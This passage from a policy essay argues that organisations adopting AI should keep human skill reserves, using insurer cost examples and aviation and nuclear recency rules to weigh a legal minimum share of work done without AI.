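Unused skills are an obvious thing to cut because maintaining them costs money every year, and a manager who cuts them will usually look efficient until something goes wrong. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that competition is already pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. Public bodies face less competition but are vulnerable to budget cuts. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* warns that AI can appear well governed on paper while relying on staff and infrastructure that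 are often the first to fail under stress.

Keeping a reserve can cost much less than giving up AI. In the earlier example of two insurers, settling a claim cost $100 with people and $80 with AI. An insurer that handles one claim in twenty by hand pays an average of $81 per claim, about 1 percent more than a rival with no reserve. Without any AI, it would pay 25 percent more. Many firms could accept a 1 percent disadvantage, at least if a regulator asked them to.

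The gap grows as AI improves. If AI could settle a claim for $10, the insurer with the reserve would pay an average of $14.50 per claim, 45 percent more than its rival. The insurer would therefore face the most pressure to cut the reserve when it depended most on AI.

A legal minimum that applies to every competitor removes much of this pressure, and aviation has had one for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in the aircraft or an approved simulator. An airline can't undercut its rivals by letting its pilots skip them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires American reactor operators to pass an operating test every year.

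These rules have only partly overcome the objection. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration warned that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand, and encouraged airlines to let them practise more. Three landings every 90 days evidently did not preserve every skill a pilot needs. Aviation and nuclear power also have two advantages that most uses of AI lack. Their skilled people are already in the cockpit or the control room, so nobody has to pay for a separate reserve. Serious failures are also usually impossible to hide. An insurer or a benefits office would have to employ people for work the AI could do more cheaply, to guard against errors that might never become public.

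A similar rule for AI could require insurers to have people settle a minimum share of claims without AI and to report how their decisions compared with the model's. Inspectors could check the numbers fairly easily. The rule would not protect insurers from competitors in countries without such a rule, and insurers would lobby harder for a lower minimum as AI became cheaper.
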